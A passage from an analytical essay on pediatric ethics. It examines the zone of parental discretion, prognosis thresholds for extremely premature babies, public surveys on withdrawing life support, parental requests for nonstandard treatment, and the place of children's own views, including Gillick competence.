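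The arithmetic also shows a weakness in the framework, which counts death and profound disability as equally poor outcomes. A baby who dies after two days of intensive care has lost little, because the baby would also have died with palliative care. The difference is two days of life and the discomfort of treatment. Years of profound disability may be much worse than that, or may be a life worth having. Two babies can both have a 71% chance of a poor outcome, even if the main risk for one is early death and for the other is profound disability. Parents could reasonably make different choices for these two babies, so doctors should tell them the chance of each outcome as well as the total.

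### Gillam's answer for the 24-week baby

Gillam concluded that nobody could be sure enough to override the parents, and her conclusion did not depend on a percentage. She thought the evidence did little to help predict how an individual baby would do. She also thought the parents and the neonatologist disagreed about what makes a good life and how much burden one may impose on a baby to achieve it, and that both views might be reasonable.

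Wilkinson's answer for the same baby depends on the missing prognosis. He thinks the neonatologist would have been justified in resuscitating against the parents' wishes if the baby had a better than 50% chance of surviving without profound disability. If the baby's prognosis was more like Mark's, he thinks the neonatologist should have let the parents decide, even though the pregnancy had reached 24 weeks.

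Most of Gillam's reasons, such as the painful procedures and the parents' opposition, would apply to Mary too. But Mary has a two-in-three chance of avoiding a poor outcome. Gillam's approach can require intensive care for Mary only if that chance is high enough, and Gillam does not say how high it must be.

The clinical ethicist Vicki Xafis, who wrote the article's third commentary, goes further and argues that figures for groups of babies vary and do not apply to a particular baby, so they cannot justify overriding parents when the prognosis is truly uncertain. This argument would rule out overriding parents in too many cases, including Jasmine's. Her 10% risk of sepsis is also a figure for a group, and nobody could know that night whether she was infected, so by this argument her parents could have taken her home without antibiotics.

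Xafis's argument is stronger when the figures are unreliable. If doctors can only guess that the chance is between 20% and 60%, rather than reliably estimate it at 33%, it may be above Wilkinson's 50% line, and a doctor who overrode the parents could not be confident of having good grounds. Leaving the decision to the parents is then a sensible default.

The article's joint conclusion blurs this difference. According to that conclusion, others should not overrule parents when there is genuine uncertainty and the baby could end up at either extreme. Mary could also end up at either extreme, yet Wilkinson's framework favors treating her.

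### How better survival moves the edge

If doctors keep the 50% line fixed, advances in medicine will gradually move babies of a given age across it. In 1995, 53% of the 24-week babies admitted to intensive care in Australia and New Zealand survived to go home. In a 2013 report the figure was 66%. Studies from Britain and the United States suggested that about 20% of surviving babies born at that age had severe disabilities. Applying the same 20% to both years gives:

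1995: 0.53 × 0.80 ≈ 42% survive without severe disability, so about 58% have a poor outcome

2013: 0.66 × 0.80 ≈ 53% survive without severe disability, so about 47% have a poor outcome

By this rough estimate, the parents of an average 24-week baby could refuse treatment in 1995, but by 2013 doctors should usually have treated the baby even if the parents refused. Refusal now fell outside the zone, though values hadn't changed, because the baby had more to lose by going untreated.

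Wilkinson's table still placed babies born at 23 and 24 weeks in the optional category. A doctor who went by the weeks would have let the parents choose, while one who went by the percentages would usually have provided intensive care. The survival figures cover only babies who reached intensive care, so they probably make the outlook at birth seem somewhat better than it was. Even so, the mismatch shows how quickly the weeks matched to a given prognosis can go out of date.

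Doctors had been slow to change their habits before. In Chicago, deaths among babies born before 26 weeks fell from 80% to 28% between 1988 and 2008, but the highest gestational age and birth weight at which doctors withheld resuscitation stayed the same. Doctors also disagreed with one another. In an Australian survey published in 2015, 94% of neonatologists would withhold resuscitation at 24 weeks if the parents asked. In earlier American and British surveys, only 40% were comfortable doing so, while 60% would resuscitate a baby born in good condition.

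All these figures are now out of date, and doctors applying the framework need current results for similar babies, ideally from their own hospital. They should also check whether those results include babies who never received intensive care. If a hospital rarely tries to save babies born at 22 weeks, nearly all of them die there, and figures that include the untreated babies make treatment look less likely to succeed than it is.

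Cabar (2026), in *Limits of life and ethical imperatives*, puts the conventional grey zone at 22 weeks to 25 weeks and 6 days, wider at both ends than the range Wilkinson reported. He notes that American guidelines allow steroids before birth from 22 weeks if the doctors plan to resuscitate the baby. At 24 weeks, he would still let parents choose between resuscitation and palliative care if the baby has no severe complications.

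As survival improves, we would expect both ends of the grey zone to move towards younger babies. Extending the zone to 22 weeks fits this, but keeping 24- and 25-week babies in it does not, unless their chances are worse than Wilkinson's estimate suggests. Cabar says that survival without profound consequences is the exception throughout this range but gives no rates for each week, so we can't tell whether the average 24-week baby still belongs in the optional category.

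### Severely disabled infants and public opinion

Counting profound disability as a poor outcome is a value judgment. In *Worth living or worth dying?*, Brick, Kahane and colleagues (2019) surveyed the British public about withdrawing life support from infants with severe disabilities. Their online sample included 130 adults, after they excluded 19 who failed attention or comprehension checks. Each participant read about six infants, four of them based on real court cases, and judged whether doctors had to continue treatment, had to withdraw it or could do either. Participants were told to ignore cost and the effects on the family.

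| Infant's condition | Must continue | Either is acceptable | Must withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware, no suffering or pleasure | 4.6% | 40.8% | 54.6% |
| Possibly aware, possible suffering, no pleasure | 8.5% | 39.2% | 52.3% |
| Aware but unable to interact, low suffering | 35.4% | 52.3% | 12.3% |
| Mentally intact but paralysed and unable to communicate | 40.8% | 43.1% | 16.2% |
| Capable of very basic relationships, low suffering | 75.4% | 20.8% | 3.8% |
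| Severely impaired, moderate to severe suffering | 37.7% | 36.9% | 25.4% |

The share of participants who accepted either course ranged from about 21% to 52%. For every infant, more participants said they would withdraw treatment if the child were theirs than said doctors had to withdraw it. So some people have a clear preference for their own child but would not impose it on another family, which is the attitude doctors need when they apply the zone.

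Brick and colleagues suggest that the three cases that divided opinion may fall within the zone. They think one of the choices may cause probable harm in the other three, where most participants agreed. That is plausible for the infant who can form basic relationships, since withdrawing treatment would end a life that most participants thought worth continuing. It does not follow for the unaware infant, who feels neither suffering nor pleasure. Most participants thought doctors had to withdraw this infant's treatment, but the case description mentions no harm from continuing it. They may have had another reason, such as dignity or cost. They had been told to ignore cost, but those who thought medical resources important were more likely to favor withdrawal.

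Respondents who accept either course support parental discretion directly. For the severely impaired infant who was suffering, 38% said that doctors must continue treatment and 25% said that they must stop, so nearly two-thirds of the sample rejected discretion, though they disagreed about what doctors must do. Their disagreement can still be a reason to let the parents decide, but that is an argument from pluralism, not evidence that the public accepts both choices.

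Brick and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and disproportionately white and female, and that short descriptions cannot capture a real child's condition. Most participants were also non-religious, which could have affected their answers considerably. The survey is better evidence that disagreement is common than of where the zone's harm boundary should lie.

### Many small refusals

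Small losses can add up, as with the missed physiotherapy sessions mentioned earlier, and small risks can combine. If parents make 50 separate choices that each carry a 1% chance of serious harm, the chance that at least one of them leads to it is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

A series of refusals is not always dangerous. Parents who refuse vitamin K are also more likely to refuse routine vaccines, but several risks of about 1 in 10,000 still add up to a very small risk. In Jasmine's case, the refusal of antibiotics was enough on its own to put her in danger, and her parents' two earlier refusals added almost nothing to that danger.

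*What's in It for the Kid?* also raises the possibility that each choice the staff accept slightly changes what they and the family regard as acceptable. Suppose a child's wellbeing would score 80 with good care, but each year the parents decline some part of that care, which lowers the score by 10. If the staff compare the child's condition after each refusal only with the condition just before it, they will see a loss of 10 every time. After four years the score is 40, and nobody has seen a loss big enough to question. The staff can guard against this by keeping a record of how the child would probably be doing with the care they first recommended.

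It is harder to say what the staff should do once they notice the pattern. Overriding the latest refusal would save the child only 10 points, because no court order can recover what the child has already lost. The earlier refusals matter mainly because they are evidence of what the parents will do next. The staff should therefore estimate the harm of the parents' whole plan from now on, such as another four years without therapy, and discuss it with them. If that harm would be significant, the staff can seek to override the plan, though overriding the parents would be hard to justify over one missed appointment.

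Parents of children with severe neurological impairment face many more of these decisions than other parents. *What's in It for the Kid?* notes that these parents may receive broader discretion because they provide lifelong care and need choices that fit their family's capacities. That is fair to the parents, but the children for whom the most decisions accumulate may then have the least outside scrutiny of each one.

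### When every option is dangerous

Gracie had spina bifida and fluid on the brain, and her oxygen could drop dangerously even on a ventilator. She could stay, perhaps for years, in intensive care, where staff could usually deal with these drops, or go home with a much higher risk of sudden death. Staying in hospital was harmful too, because she could not easily play with her sister, and children who live in intensive care commonly sleep badly and spend long periods bored or in discomfort.

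*As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)* proposes a way to decide when doctors may support the riskier option, which it borrows from the management of risk in other high-risk industries. Three conditions must hold:

1. The family and doctors take the risk for the sake of something morally desirable, such as a better life for the child or time together as a family.
2. They reduce the risk as far as is practically achievable.
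3. The benefits to the child outweigh the harms overall.

The second condition is the most useful. Staff who use the five questions usually compare the parents' choice as it stands with the doctors' recommendation. Under ALARP, they must first try to make the parents' choice safer. For Gracie, this meant arranging intensive nursing at home, and the hospital's ethics advisory group supported the plan if the risks could be made as low as reasonably practicable. An option that would be too dangerous with untrained carers may be acceptable with trained ones, so a hospital that has not tried to arrange help should hesitate to conclude that the parents' choice is outside the zone.

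The third condition requires the same difficult weighing of a child's interests as the best-interests standard, though it is less demanding because the benefits only have to outweigh the harms. It could also rule out every option. If every option would bring a child more harm than benefit, the family still has to choose one, and the least bad option should be acceptable.

"Practicable" also leaves room for disagreement. Finding and training carers took a long time, and Gracie spent most of her life in hospital while her family waited. More preparation could have made her discharge safer but would have kept her in hospital for more of a life that was likely to be short. The delay was itself a harm, so making her discharge as safe as possible was not always best for her.

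Gracie went home at 16 months. After a week she returned to hospital urgently with a pressure sore that had exposed the tube draining fluid from her brain. She developed a serious infection and died a few weeks later. Her mother said the week at home was the happiest time of their lives and that the family would fight to do it again. Gracie's death does not show that the decision to send her home was wrong, because everyone knew about the danger when they made it, and staying in intensive care would not have guaranteed her a long life.

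## When parents request treatment that doctors do not recommend

A doctor who grants a parent's request has to prescribe the drug, order the test or perform the operation, sometimes while believing it is a mistake. Accepting a refusal only requires the doctor not to intervene. Gracie could go home only because staff arranged intensive nursing for her there, whereas Jasmine's parents just needed the staff to leave her alone.

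The zone of parental discretion gives less guidance about requests for treatment than about refusals. When a refusal falls in the zone, staff should not impose the treatment, so the parents get what they wanted. When a request falls in the zone, parents may ask and staff may agree, but whether staff must agree is still an open question. The zone's developers wrote in The Conversation that it is ethical for doctors to accept a good-enough option that parents want, which permits doctors to agree but does not require them to. Diekema also thinks doctors should consider requests carefully and respectfully but need not always follow them. Gillam is less consistent. She told the Pediatric Ethics Podcast that suboptimal decisions in the zone should be "respected and acted upon", but later in the interview she defended clinicians' right to decide what they will and won't do.

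Diekema's harm principle doesn't require a doctor to prove that a requested treatment would be harmful before declining it, because the doctor can decline without involving the state.

Many requests for one treatment also involve refusing another, though. Gillam mentioned Jehovah's Witness parents whose child had a form of anemia that drugs could manage but transfusions would manage better. The drugs also reduced the growth of the child's spine. If the doctors had declined to prescribe them, the child would have had either no treatment or a transfusion against the parents' wishes. Before declining a request, staff need to know what treatment, if any, the child will get instead.

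### The ventilated child

The parents who want ventilation to continue for their severely brain-damaged child are asking for a treatment that has already started. The staff would have to act whether they stopped it or continued it.

Gillam's group found it easier to ask whether ventilation was harming this child, who probably feels nothing, than whether dying would be best. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose death counts as 0. One member thinks life has value in itself and rates continued ventilation at 5, another thinks only experiences matter and rates it at 0, and a third finds it undignified and rates it at −5. Medical tests can't resolve this disagreement. But none of them thinks continuing would harm the child by anything close to the 30 points that counted as significant harm in the earlier examples, so they can all agree that ventilation isn't causing significant harm.

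That answer depends on evidence that the child is not suffering. Gillam said that clinicians worry about suffering even when a child is sedated and shows no objective sign of it. The worry is reasonable, because sedation can hide signs of distress as well as relieve it. A 10% chance of serious pain lasting months would be a strong reason to stop treatment, just as a 10% chance of sepsis was a strong reason to give Jasmine antibiotics. Staff can lower the chance of pain by giving pain relief on the assumption that the child can feel pain. If they can't keep the child comfortable, the parents' request no longer falls in the zone.

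Clinicians also worry that the child will lose the chance of what they regard as a good death. As Gillam described it, staff withdraw ventilation at a planned time, when the parents are as ready as they can be, and the child dies quietly with everyone there. Without a plan, the child may spend more months in intensive care, go into cardiac arrest and die after an attempt at resuscitation. Some parents, however, think a good death is one in which the child fights to the end.

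The missed death is hard to count as a significant harm to a child who is unaware of it. Parents and staff may feel the loss much more, and they will remember it for years. Part of the loss is also avoidable, because ventilation and resuscitation are separate treatments. The parents could agree that staff will continue ventilation but won't attempt resuscitation if the heart stops.

The interviewer asked Gillam whether her service had ever recommended withdrawing life support against the parents' wishes. She recalled no case of advising that ventilation be stopped, but she did recall advice against continuing dialysis, against supporting a child in the hope of a liver transplant, and against continuing an experimental treatment for a mitochondrial disease, which impairs how cells produce energy. She didn't explain the difference. One possibility is that the children in the cases she recalled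 could feel the burdens of treatment.

### A leg that surgeons might have saved

Most of the early referrals to Gillam's service concerned children in intensive care, but staff later referred other kinds of disputes. In one, parents wanted surgeons to amputate a leg that might have been saved. They thought their child would be better off having a prosthesis than going through all the attempts at reconstruction.

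The parents' view is not obviously wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reconstruction has a 60% chance of success, which would leave the child at 85. If it fails, the child loses the leg anyway after years of surgery and ends up at 55. The average is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 55 = 73. If immediate amputation, the parents' choice, would leave the child at 70, it lowers the expected result by only 3 points. A surgeon who expected reconstruction to succeed more often, or who thought worse of life with a prosthesis, would calculate a larger loss. Amputation is also irreversible, whereas a family that tries reconstruction can still choose amputation later.

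Gillam thought the parents' decision looked to be in the zone. But a surgeon still had to remove the leg "when he thought it wasn't the right thing". She thought this raised a separate ethical consideration, the clinician's personal and professional integrity.

A surgeon who appeals to integrity may in fact be making a judgment about harm. He may think that the parents have underestimated what reconstruction can achieve. If so, he should say this at the consultation, where other people can check his evidence. It can help to ask him whether he would try to stop a willing colleague from doing the operation. If he would, he is making a claim about what is good for the child, and if not, his objection is to doing it himself.

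Even then, the surgeon presumably doesn't want to amputate because he thinks it is worse for the child. He can consistently believe that the parents may choose amputation and that he should not perform it if doctors and parents have different duties. Parents may choose less than the best partly because they have other children and needs of their own. The surgeon has no comparable interest in whether this child keeps the leg, and Archard and colleagues quote guidance that doctors' first concern must be their patient. On this view, integrity is a limit separate from the harm threshold, and it amounts to a best-interests standard for the surgeon's own acts.

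This standard could leave parents with no latitude over requests. If every doctor declined to provide any treatment that was less than the best, parents could get a second-best option only by refusing the best one. In a review of the 2016 book, Thompson suggests considering a "zone of doctor discretion" alongside the parents' zone. A reasonable version would give a doctor's objection more weight the more the request demands of the doctor, and less weight the worse off the child would be if the doctor declined. Removing a leg, for example, demands far more of a doctor than prescribing a slightly weaker drug.

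Gillam added that a clinician may feel strongly that a proposal is a bad idea but find it hard to say why. That feeling may come from years of seeing a harm that nobody has mentioned yet, or only from unfamiliarity with the proposal. The group should ask the clinician which it is before treating the feeling as a veto.

### Unproven drugs for a dying child

Hospitals now sequence the genes of some children's cancers, and the results can point to drugs that nobody has used for that cancer before. Gillam said suggestions to try such drugs used to come from an unusually keen clinician or determined parent, but are now routine.

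The harm test rules out few new drugs for dying children, because the child would otherwise die, the drug might work, and there is little evidence that it is harmful. But that evidence is limited because hardly anyone has studied the drug, and side effects and hospital visits can spoil the child's last weeks at home.

Suppose a drug has a 2% chance of a gain worth 60 points and a 30% chance of making the remaining weeks worse by 10 points. The expected gain is 1.2 points and the expected loss is 3, so giving the drug is slightly worse than not giving it. The request still falls in the zone, because the difference is nowhere near a significant harm and the parents may reasonably give the chance of survival more weight than it has in this calculation. A doctor who agrees can limit the harm by deciding with the parents beforehand which side effects, or how many weeks without improvement, would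 be a reason to stop. The mitochondrial case shows that Gillam's service does not support experimental treatment indefinitely.

A doctor who won't provide a treatment that parents request may be able to refer the family to one who will. English law does not require doctors to treat against their clinical judgment, but Archard and colleagues expect that a harm threshold would put pressure on them to help others provide the treatment, especially once the parents had found a willing clinician. Referral helps a doctor who objects only to taking part, but not one who believes the treatment is bad for the child, because the child will still receive it.

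### Second-best treatment

Nair and colleagues studied requests for a substitute drug. Their example was a premature baby who lacked surfactant, a substance the lungs need to work properly. The parents were Muslim and objected to the standard drug because it came from pigs. A drug made from cattle was less effective and more expensive. A synthetic one might be equally effective but cost more than either.

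Most participants in their online survey, cited earlier on the risk of death, were between 25 and 34, and women outnumbered men. Just over half had a religious affiliation, and more than a third considered themselves atheists. The researchers told half the participants that the parents' objection was religious and the other half that it was ethical.

As mentioned earlier, participants were slightly more willing to let the parents refuse treatment than to give the baby the least effective substitute. A doctor who accepts the refusal rather than give the weak drug raises the baby's risk of death by a percentage point to avoid giving poor treatment. Withholding the weak drug makes sense only if the baby will then get the standard one.

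The survey also asked about substitutes that worked equally well but cost more than the standard $400. Among participants, 45% agreed or strongly agreed with an extra $100, and 35% with an extra $500. At an extra $100,000, 59% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and at $1 million, 66% did. Nair and colleagues conclude that majority support ended between $100 and $500 extra, a majority that must include people who agreed only mildly.

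Participants were generally more willing to grant requests made for religious reasons. When all participants compared five reasons, they preferred Muslim, Christian and Jewish objections to vegan ones, and vegan objections to an irrational fear of allergy. But they were less willing to grant a refusal of transfusion when the parents' reason was religious (average agreement of 4.08 out of 7) than when it was not (4.35).

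Nair and colleagues then applied five ethical frameworks to the surfactant case. A strict best-interests test ruled out the less effective drug. The other four gave no clear answer. Two of these, the zone and Diekema's harm principle, were inconclusive because they don't specify how much risk is significant or how much harm is serious.

They therefore proposed the Reasonable-Choice Threshold Model. The doctor first checks that the parents are competent to decide and then that their reason is acceptable, which excludes trivial and irrational reasons. If both hold, the request must stay below a fixed limit for extra cost and a limit for harm that varies with severity:

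| Severity of the possible harm | Examples | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Death, long-term disability | Below 5% |
| Medium | A painful procedure, more surgery, a short illness | Below 15% |
| Small | A somewhat painful procedure, a slightly longer illness | Below 50% |
| Trivial | Very brief pain | Up to 100% |

The cattle-derived drug narrowly passes. It costs $493 more, against a limit of $500, and Nair and colleagues estimate that it raises the risk of death by about 4.5 percentage points, from 6.4% to 10.9%. They call 6.4% and 10.9% reductions in risk, but that would make the cattle-derived drug the better one, so their argument works only if the figures are death rates.

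Nair and colleagues offer these limits as a starting point for debate. At a limit of 5%, doctors would have to overrule about 20 couples to prevent one death. Five percent is also 500 times the yearly risk of dying in a car, which they put at about 1 in 10,000. Nearly everyone lets parents impose that risk on a child. They also consider limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% but do not choose among them.

The limits also fit poorly with the expected-harm reasoning they are supposed to follow. If a 5% chance of death is as bad as a 50% chance of a slightly longer illness, then a slightly longer illness is a tenth as bad as death, which hardly anyone believes. Either the limit for death is too high or the limit for minor illness is too low. There is more reason to doubt the limit for death, because it comes from the survey of what a small sample of Americans would tolerate in a hypothetical case.

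A cost limit is easier to defend, since money spent on an expensive substitute cannot be spent on other patients. Nair and colleagues would let parents pay the difference, though they recognize that this conflicts with strictly egalitarian health systems such as Britain's National Health Service.

### Surgery on healthy children

In one case in *When Doctors and Parents Disagree*, a father wants surgeons to pin back his young daughter's ears so that other children won't tease her at school. The case appears in a part of the book about requests involving healthy children. The other two chapters in that part cover genetic carrier testing and genital cosmetic surgery for an adolescent, according to a listing by the legal publisher Irwin Law.

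The girl isn't ill, so the operation has to be compared with leaving her ears alone rather than with a recommended treatment. According to Healthdirect's *Pinnaplasty (child)*, an Australian guide for parents, the operation doesn't benefit a child's physical health, and the only reason to do it is to improve the child's confidence and comfort with their appearance. The guide also lists infection, pain and unsightly scarring among the possible risks.

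There is some evidence of a psychological benefit. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Pinnaplasty policy* (2019) cites a study of 107 children who, after the operation, scored better on a standard checklist for anxiety and depression, social problems and several other difficulties. But a psychiatric clinic had referred 53% of them because they were already very distressed about their ears, and children who enter a study at their worst often improve somewhat even without treatment. The study is a reason to operate on a distressed child, but it offers little evidence about the father's daughter if nobody has teased her yet. The policy also notes that some children with protruding ears have no such problems.

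Waiting would do less harm to a girl whose father requests otoplasty, surgery to reshape the ears, than to a deaf child who might have a cochlear implant, because otoplasty doesn't depend on an early period of learning. The Royal Children's Hospital's *Ear surgery Otoplasty* gives 5 to 14 as the usual age range and advises parents to wait until the child wants the change. Operating now probably wouldn't cause the girl significant harm, so her father's request passes the harm test and falls within the zone of parental discretion. This result is uncomfortable because the operation may not benefit her at all.

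Surgeons seem to set a lower bar than significant harm for declining parents' requests. For *'Operating is the easy part'* (2019), Notini, Gillam and colleagues interviewed 22 Australian surgeons about parents' requests for surgery to change a child's facial appearance. The surgeons considered the child's wishes, how severe the facial difference was, how much the child had left to grow and why the parents were asking. Some suspected that parents were serving their own interests. Most seemed comfortable declining when they thought surgery was not in the child's best interests. *Ethical Considerations in Pediatric External Ear Surgery* (2025) likewise makes the operating surgeon responsible for putting the child's best interests first.

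Some of the surgeons told Notini and colleagues that they give way if the parents persist. Persistence may show that a family is more troubled than the surgeon had realized, which is worth finding out. Otherwise it does not strengthen the case for the operation, and giving way to it favors parents who are good at insisting.

### Treatment that is harmless but futile

Pickering worried that the zone "appears to support" futile interventions as long as they do no significant harm. His examples were aesthetic surgery and tests that doctors see no reason for. He also thought it might restrict professionals' legitimate autonomy too much. Aesthetic surgery is a poor example of futility if it relieves a child's distress, because it then achieves its purpose. A test that cannot affect a child's care is a better example.

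His worry is justified if staff must carry out every request that falls in the zone. It is much weaker if the zone only permits them to agree, since a doctor can then decline a pointless test without claiming that it would harm anyone. A pointless blood test can also do more harm than the brief pain of the needle, because a false positive can lead to scans, biopsies and weeks of fear.

An American presidential commission proposed a similar permission in 1983. Under its guidance, as adapted in a table in *Who should decide for critically ill neonates and how* (Wilkinson, 2016), doctors should provide futile treatment that parents want for a newborn "unless provider declines to do so". The commission thought that doctors should accept the parents' choice if it didn't cause the child substantial suffering, but that professionals who found futile treatment personally offensive could withdraw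 from the case. Wilkinson replies that even painless treatment may be wrong if it harms others, as it can when intensive care beds are scarce.

Leaving the matter to individual conscience also means the child's treatment can depend on which doctor is on duty. If every doctor in the unit declines, the hospital has to decide whether to look for a willing doctor elsewhere, and the commission's exception for personal offense doesn't help it decide. A hospital needs a reason that would apply to any child in the same condition. Cabar gives such a reason for newborns with irreversible organ failure and chronic pain, and expects the team to limit what parents can insist on. But those babies are in pain, so the harm test would already protect them.

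Public opinion gives no clear guidance about painless cases. American participants surveyed by Nair and colleagues were fairly willing to prolong treatment that doctors called futile, with agreement averaging about 5 out of 7 whether or not the parents' reason was religious. Yet just over half of the British participants surveyed by Brick and colleagues thought doctors had to withdraw treatment from an infant with no awareness. The results may differ partly because the British participants were told to ignore the effects on the family, while the Americans were responding to a request from parents.

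People can also disagree about whether a treatment is futile, because that depends on what it is for. A doctor who thinks the purpose of ventilation is to restore the brain-damaged child's awareness will call it futile, because it will not do that. The parents may want it to keep their child alive, which it does. A doctor who declines such a request should therefore tell the parents which aim the treatment cannot achieve, and not use the word "futile" to settle whether their own aim is worth pursuing.

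## The child's views, the parents' reasons and who judges

The surgeons whom Notini and colleagues interviewed considered whether the child wanted the operation, but the five questions of the zone of parental discretion don't cover this. Priscilla Alderson, a British researcher who has studied children's consent to treatment for decades, finds this omission the most surprising thing about the tool.

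Alderson's 2017 article began as a review of *When Doctors and Parents Disagree* but became largely an argument about what the book leaves out. She accepts that a case about a baby can be told without the patient's opinion. But the book's patients also include a 13-year-old with life-limiting cancer who finds physiotherapy painful, a 14-year-old girl who might have more chemotherapy with little hope of success, and a 15-year-old whose mother requested cosmetic genital surgery for her. Alderson thinks adults can't properly judge the benefits and harms of such treatment without asking the patient.

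She goes too far when she says that the zone treats children as property for adults to dispose of as they see fit. Owners may usually destroy their property, but the zone exists partly to stop parents from seriously harming their child. Her complaint about the missing patients doesn't depend on this claim.

### Children who know their illness well

Between 1989 and 1991, Alderson asked 120 children having major orthopedic surgery, their parents and 70 hospital staff at what age a child could decide about treatment as competently as the parents. The children were aged 8 to 15 and had already had more than four operations on average. The answers ranged from 3 to 21. The psychologist who said 3 was thinking of a boy with hemophilia who could explain his illness, how he could give himself injections and why he needed them.

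An 8-year-old girl with achondroplasia, a genetic condition that causes short stature, firmly chose agonizing surgery to lengthen her legs, and she chose it again at 15. Another girl of short stature was just as firmly against treatment and wanted people to accept her as she was.

These two girls' cases show the problem with ignoring the child's views. Adults could reasonably disagree about whether leg-lengthening is worth the pain, so both choosing and refusing it could fall within the zone of parental discretion. If staff considered only the parents' wishes and the effects on a typical child, they could let each girl's parents choose the opposite of what she wanted.

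Most of the patients Alderson studied had long experience of illness, and she doesn't claim that children in general can decide at 8. She argues that a few such cases are enough to refute the claim that no young child can. In *Bodily integrity and autonomy of the youngest children and consent to their healthcare* (2023), she adds that her findings are less relevant to emergencies, controversial treatments and children who face a new problem without related experience. Her findings therefore don't affect the case of Jasmine's heel-prick test, but they are relevant to a teenager who has lived with cancer for years.

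### Gillick competence

English law recognized some children's capacity to decide long before Gillam described the zone. In 1982, Victoria Gillick went to court to stop doctors from giving her daughters contraceptive advice or treatment without her consent while they were under 16. *Love Carefully and Without ‘Over-bearing Fears’* recounts that she lost in 1983 and won on appeal in 1984, but that the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against her.

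In *Gillick*, Lord Scarman held that parents' right to decide about treatment for a child under 16 "terminates if and when the child achieves a sufficient understanding" of what the doctors propose. Doctors now call such a child Gillick competent. Lord Denning said in 1970 that the parental right "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice". Alderson complains that the book on the zone never mentions *Gillick*, although the ruling influences the law in the authors' own countries.

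The ruling gave power to doctors as well as to children, because a doctor usually judges whether the child is competent. *Love Carefully and Without ‘Over-bearing Fears’* describes the outcome as placing medical authority above parental authority. If a doctor wrongly thinks a child doesn't understand, the child gains nothing from the ruling.

It also concerned consent rather than refusal. In two cases in the early 1990s, Lord Donaldson said that parents could consent to treatment their child refused, because doctors need valid consent from only one person. Serjeants' Inn's *Medical Treatment*, a guide to the law by barristers, now states that a parent's consent cannot override a Gillick-competent child's refusal. A court may still order the treatment.

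The zone of parental discretion differs from the "zone of parental control", an English legal idea about which treatments parents have the legal power to authorize. Thomas, Chipchase and colleagues (2015) discuss the latter in *The application of mental health legislation in younger children*, in connection with a young child's psychiatric admission.

### The reply from Melbourne

Gillam, with Rosalind McDougall, Merle Spriggs and Clare Delany, answered Alderson in *The zone of parental discretion and the complexity of paediatrics* (2018). They explained that their research began with clinicians asking them what to do when parents seemed to be choosing a treatment that wasn't in the child's best interests. Alderson studies the much broader question of children's part in decisions about treatment and research. Gillam's group saw the two kinds of work as detailed studies of different parts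 of pediatric ethics, and held that using the zone is compatible with valuing children's rights and views.

This is a fair defense of a tool for deadlocks between adults. Staff at a consultation can use the five questions and also ask a teenager what she wants. But they still need to know what to do if she disagrees with her parents' choice and that choice would not seriously harm her.

The defense also doesn't help a child whose parents and doctors agree. If the mother of the 15-year-old had found a willing surgeon, the adults would not have been deadlocked, even if the girl hated the idea. Gillam's service does review some cases without waiting for a dispute. She told the Pediatric Ethics Podcast that, at the clinicians' request, it reviews every proposal at her hospital to preserve the fertility of a child who has not reached puberty. A similar routine for elective surgery on teenagers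 would give someone outside the treating team a reason to ask patients what they think.

### Whether a child's refusal is evidence or a claim

A child's refusal can be evidence about how a treatment will affect that child. Alderson explains that children with type 1 diabetes need to understand and accept their insulin injections from about age 4, because otherwise adults may end up using force every day. Heart surgeons cancel non-urgent operations when a 4-year-old vigorously refuses the anesthetic mask, and refer the child for play therapy until the child can accept it. This evidence fits the five questions as they stand, since the fear and the struggle are effects on the child.

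But suppose a toddler screams all the way through a blood test, while a 15-year-old calmly explains why she doesn't want one. If a refusal matters only because it predicts distress, the toddler's counts for more. Most people would say the reverse, so they must think the 15-year-old has some claim to decide what happens to her, apart from how upset she would be. Alderson connects this claim with bodily integrity. She points out that the law requires a stronger justification for treating a patient who has refused than for withholding a treatment a patient has requested.

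Alderson's best-known kind of example is the refusal of a life-saving heart transplant. In rare cases, doctors accept this refusal from a child as young as 6, but only after weeks of discussion, and they keep the child on the waiting list in case the child changes their mind. Alderson sees this as respect for the child's decision. But she also reports that hearts are scarce and that clinicians must give them to the children who will cooperate best with lifelong daily care, so a doctor who cared only about results could follow the same policy.

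Diekema describes the case of Dennis Lindberg, a 14-year-old with leukemia who had an estimated 70% chance of a cure if he had chemotherapy and blood transfusions. Dennis was a Jehovah's Witness and refused the transfusions. His aunt and guardian shared his faith and supported him. A judge in Washington State declared him a mature minor, meaning that he could decide for himself, and he died.

Giving up a 70% chance of a cure is a significant harm, so the aunt's decision alone would have been far outside the zone. The judge was right only if Dennis had a claim of his own that outweighed the harm. That depends on whether the decision was really his, which is hard to be sure of because he depended on an aunt who shared his beliefs.

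Many people would deny that a 14-year-old like Dennis is entitled to refuse transfusions. Turnham, Binik and Wilkinson (2020), in *Minority report*, observe that mature minors are not usually allowed to refuse treatment when refusal would harm them. On that view, competent children have about as much latitude over their own care as parents have over a young child's, and Dennis should have had the transfusions.

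One can decide most cases without settling that dispute. When a child understands the options and none of them would seriously harm her, her choice should prevail over her parents'. Parents choose for a young child because she can't, and that reason no longer applies once she can. The parents' own interests still count, since they may have to drive her to appointments for years, but those interests seem a poor reason to lengthen the legs of a girl who doesn't want it. Parents' discretion would then shrink as their child grew up, much as Lord Denning described.

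Some children will never be able to make such a claim in words. *What's in It for the Kid?*, by four clinicians at the Royal Children's Hospital, deals with children who have severe neurological impairment. It holds that every child has preferences, whatever their capacity to decide. Staff can learn something about those preferences from what calms a child or makes her flinch. The article recommends asking what the child would gain from a proposed treatment, using the child's name in the question. It also warns that clinicians who don't examine their own beliefs may substitute those beliefs for the child's preferences.

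### Why Gillam sets the parents' motives aside

Staff often worry about parents' reasons as well as their decisions. Some parents refuse treatment because of their religion, and others because they are frightened or have misunderstood what the doctors said. Stewart reports that Gillam considers all such reasons irrelevant to whether a decision is in the zone, because that depends only on harm to the child.

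Baby P's parents refused heart surgery because their sect considers whatever is natural to be good. Another couple might refuse it after reading the survival figures and concluding that the operations would be too hard on him. Either way, he would probably die within a month. If the surgery offered him the same prospects, it would be strange to override the sect members' refusal but protect the other couple's. Likewise, a harmless decision does not become harmful because the parents have a silly reason for it. Judging decisions by their effect on the child also protects parents with unpopular beliefs, since they don't have to defend their religion to a committee.

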